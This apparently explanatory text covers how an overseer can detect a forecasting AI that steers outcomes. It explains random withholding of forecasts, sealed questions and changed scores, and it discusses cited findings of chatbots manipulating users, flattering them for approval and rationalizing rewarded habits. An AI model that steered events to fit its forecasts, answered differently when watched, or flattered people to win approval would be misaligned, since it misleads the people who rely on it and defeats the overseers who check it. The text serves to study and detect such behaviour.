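An overseer can measure a forecaster's influence without looking inside it. The system makes and stores a forecast for every question, and then some forecasts are withheld at random. Nobody reads the withheld forecasts until the outcome is known. The overseer compares how often events happen after published forecasts with how often they happen after withheld forecasts that gave about the same probability. The random withholding works like the counterfactual oracle's erasures, but it is used only to measure influence, not to train the system.

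Here is an invented example. A site makes 1,000 forecasts near 0.8, publishes 900 and withholds 100. The event happens in 78% of the published cases and 60% of the withheld ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 900 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap more than three times its standard error, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 28 points. Smaller effects need much more data. If the rates were 78% and 73%, the site would need around 3,500 forecasts, with one in ten withheld, before the gap was even twice its standard error.

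The forecasts to hold back have to be chosen at random. If editors chose them, they might pick the doubtful ones, which would create a gap even if the forecasts had no influence. The overseer should also make the comparison separately for high and low forecasts. Publishing a forecast of 0.8 may make an event more likely and publishing 0.2 may make it less likely, so the two effects could cancel out in an overall average.

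Some forecasts are hard to test this way. If rival sites publish their own forecasts, the gap measures only the effect this site adds. A national election happens only once, so a site can't compare the results with and without its forecast. A hospital may not want to hide a warning from a patient's doctor. It could instead introduce the model in randomly chosen wards first and compare patients' outcomes.

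### From influence to motive

The 18-point gap shows that publishing the forecasts made the event more likely, but not why the system gave those forecasts. A model that had overestimated the chances could produce the same gap if readers believed its forecasts and acted in ways that made them almost accurate. So could an honest forecaster that had learned how readers react and published a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once readers have reacted to it. A system with an incentive to make events more predictable might also produce this gap by choosing the most extreme of several fixed points.

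The published record gives one clue. The event happened in 78% of cases with a forecast near 0.8, so there is little sign of the exaggeration that an ordinary Brier score would encourage. Other evidence would have to come from the training process and from further tests:

- **The training history.** If no reward, update or choice between versions depended on what happened after publication, training gave the system no reason to steer. If the developers kept whichever version did best in live use, it did.
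- **Sealed questions.** The overseer can tell the system that nobody will read its answer. A change is not suspicious by itself, because an honest crowdfunding forecaster would move from 0.6 to 0.5. A system that reported 0.5 when sealed and 1 when published would be much more worrying.
- **A changed score.** Developers can train two copies on live forecasts, and add a fixed penalty whenever the event happens to the score of only one. The penalty makes no difference to an honest forecaster. If one copy learns to push its forecasts up and the other down, their training has taught them to use their influence.
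- **The system's internal workings.** Researchers would need to find more than a model of how readers react, since an honest forecaster needs one too. Evidence of motive would be a calculation that compares possible answers by the score each would bring about.

Asking the system to explain itself is less useful. When Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbots reason privately, they found some apparent plans to manipulate users, but more often they found rationalizations for whatever behavior training had rewarded. A chatbot might give an innocent explanation for a harmful habit without having a separate plan to deceive.

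### Reach and trust

A forecast has more influence when more people believe it. On the crowdfunding site, the Brier score can encourage errors of up to 25 points, but that limit might fall to 5 if only a fifth as many backers took the forecasts seriously. Trust increases both what a system can gain by steering and what its readers lose. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, signs of actual harm were more common among users who treated the chatbot as an authority or were strongly attached to it. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that flattery builds trust, so a chatbot trained for approval may gain influence as its advice gets worse.

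When many people use an advisory system, even rare failures happen often. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the rates they report, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs.

A large audience also makes selection more sensitive to small differences. Suppose one version of a chatbot gets a thumbs-up from 70% of users and a slightly more flattering one from 70.5%. With 1,000 users per version, the company couldn't tell them apart, because the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. With a million users per version, the standard error would be about 0.06 points, and the company would reliably pick the more flattering version.

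Finally, when everyone relies on a single system, its mistakes happen everywhere at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each build their own model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of containing a harmful error. About five hospitals will probably have a problem, and the others can serve as a comparison. If all 100 buy the same model, there is a 5% chance that every hospital has the error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses the term *performative power* for a firm's ability to change a population through its predictions, and notes that firms with a lot of it can steer people towards more profitable outcomes. Such a firm would also be the hardest to check from outside, because its predictions would have affected almost everyone, leaving few people for comparison. An overseer would need the firm's cooperation to withhold some predictions.
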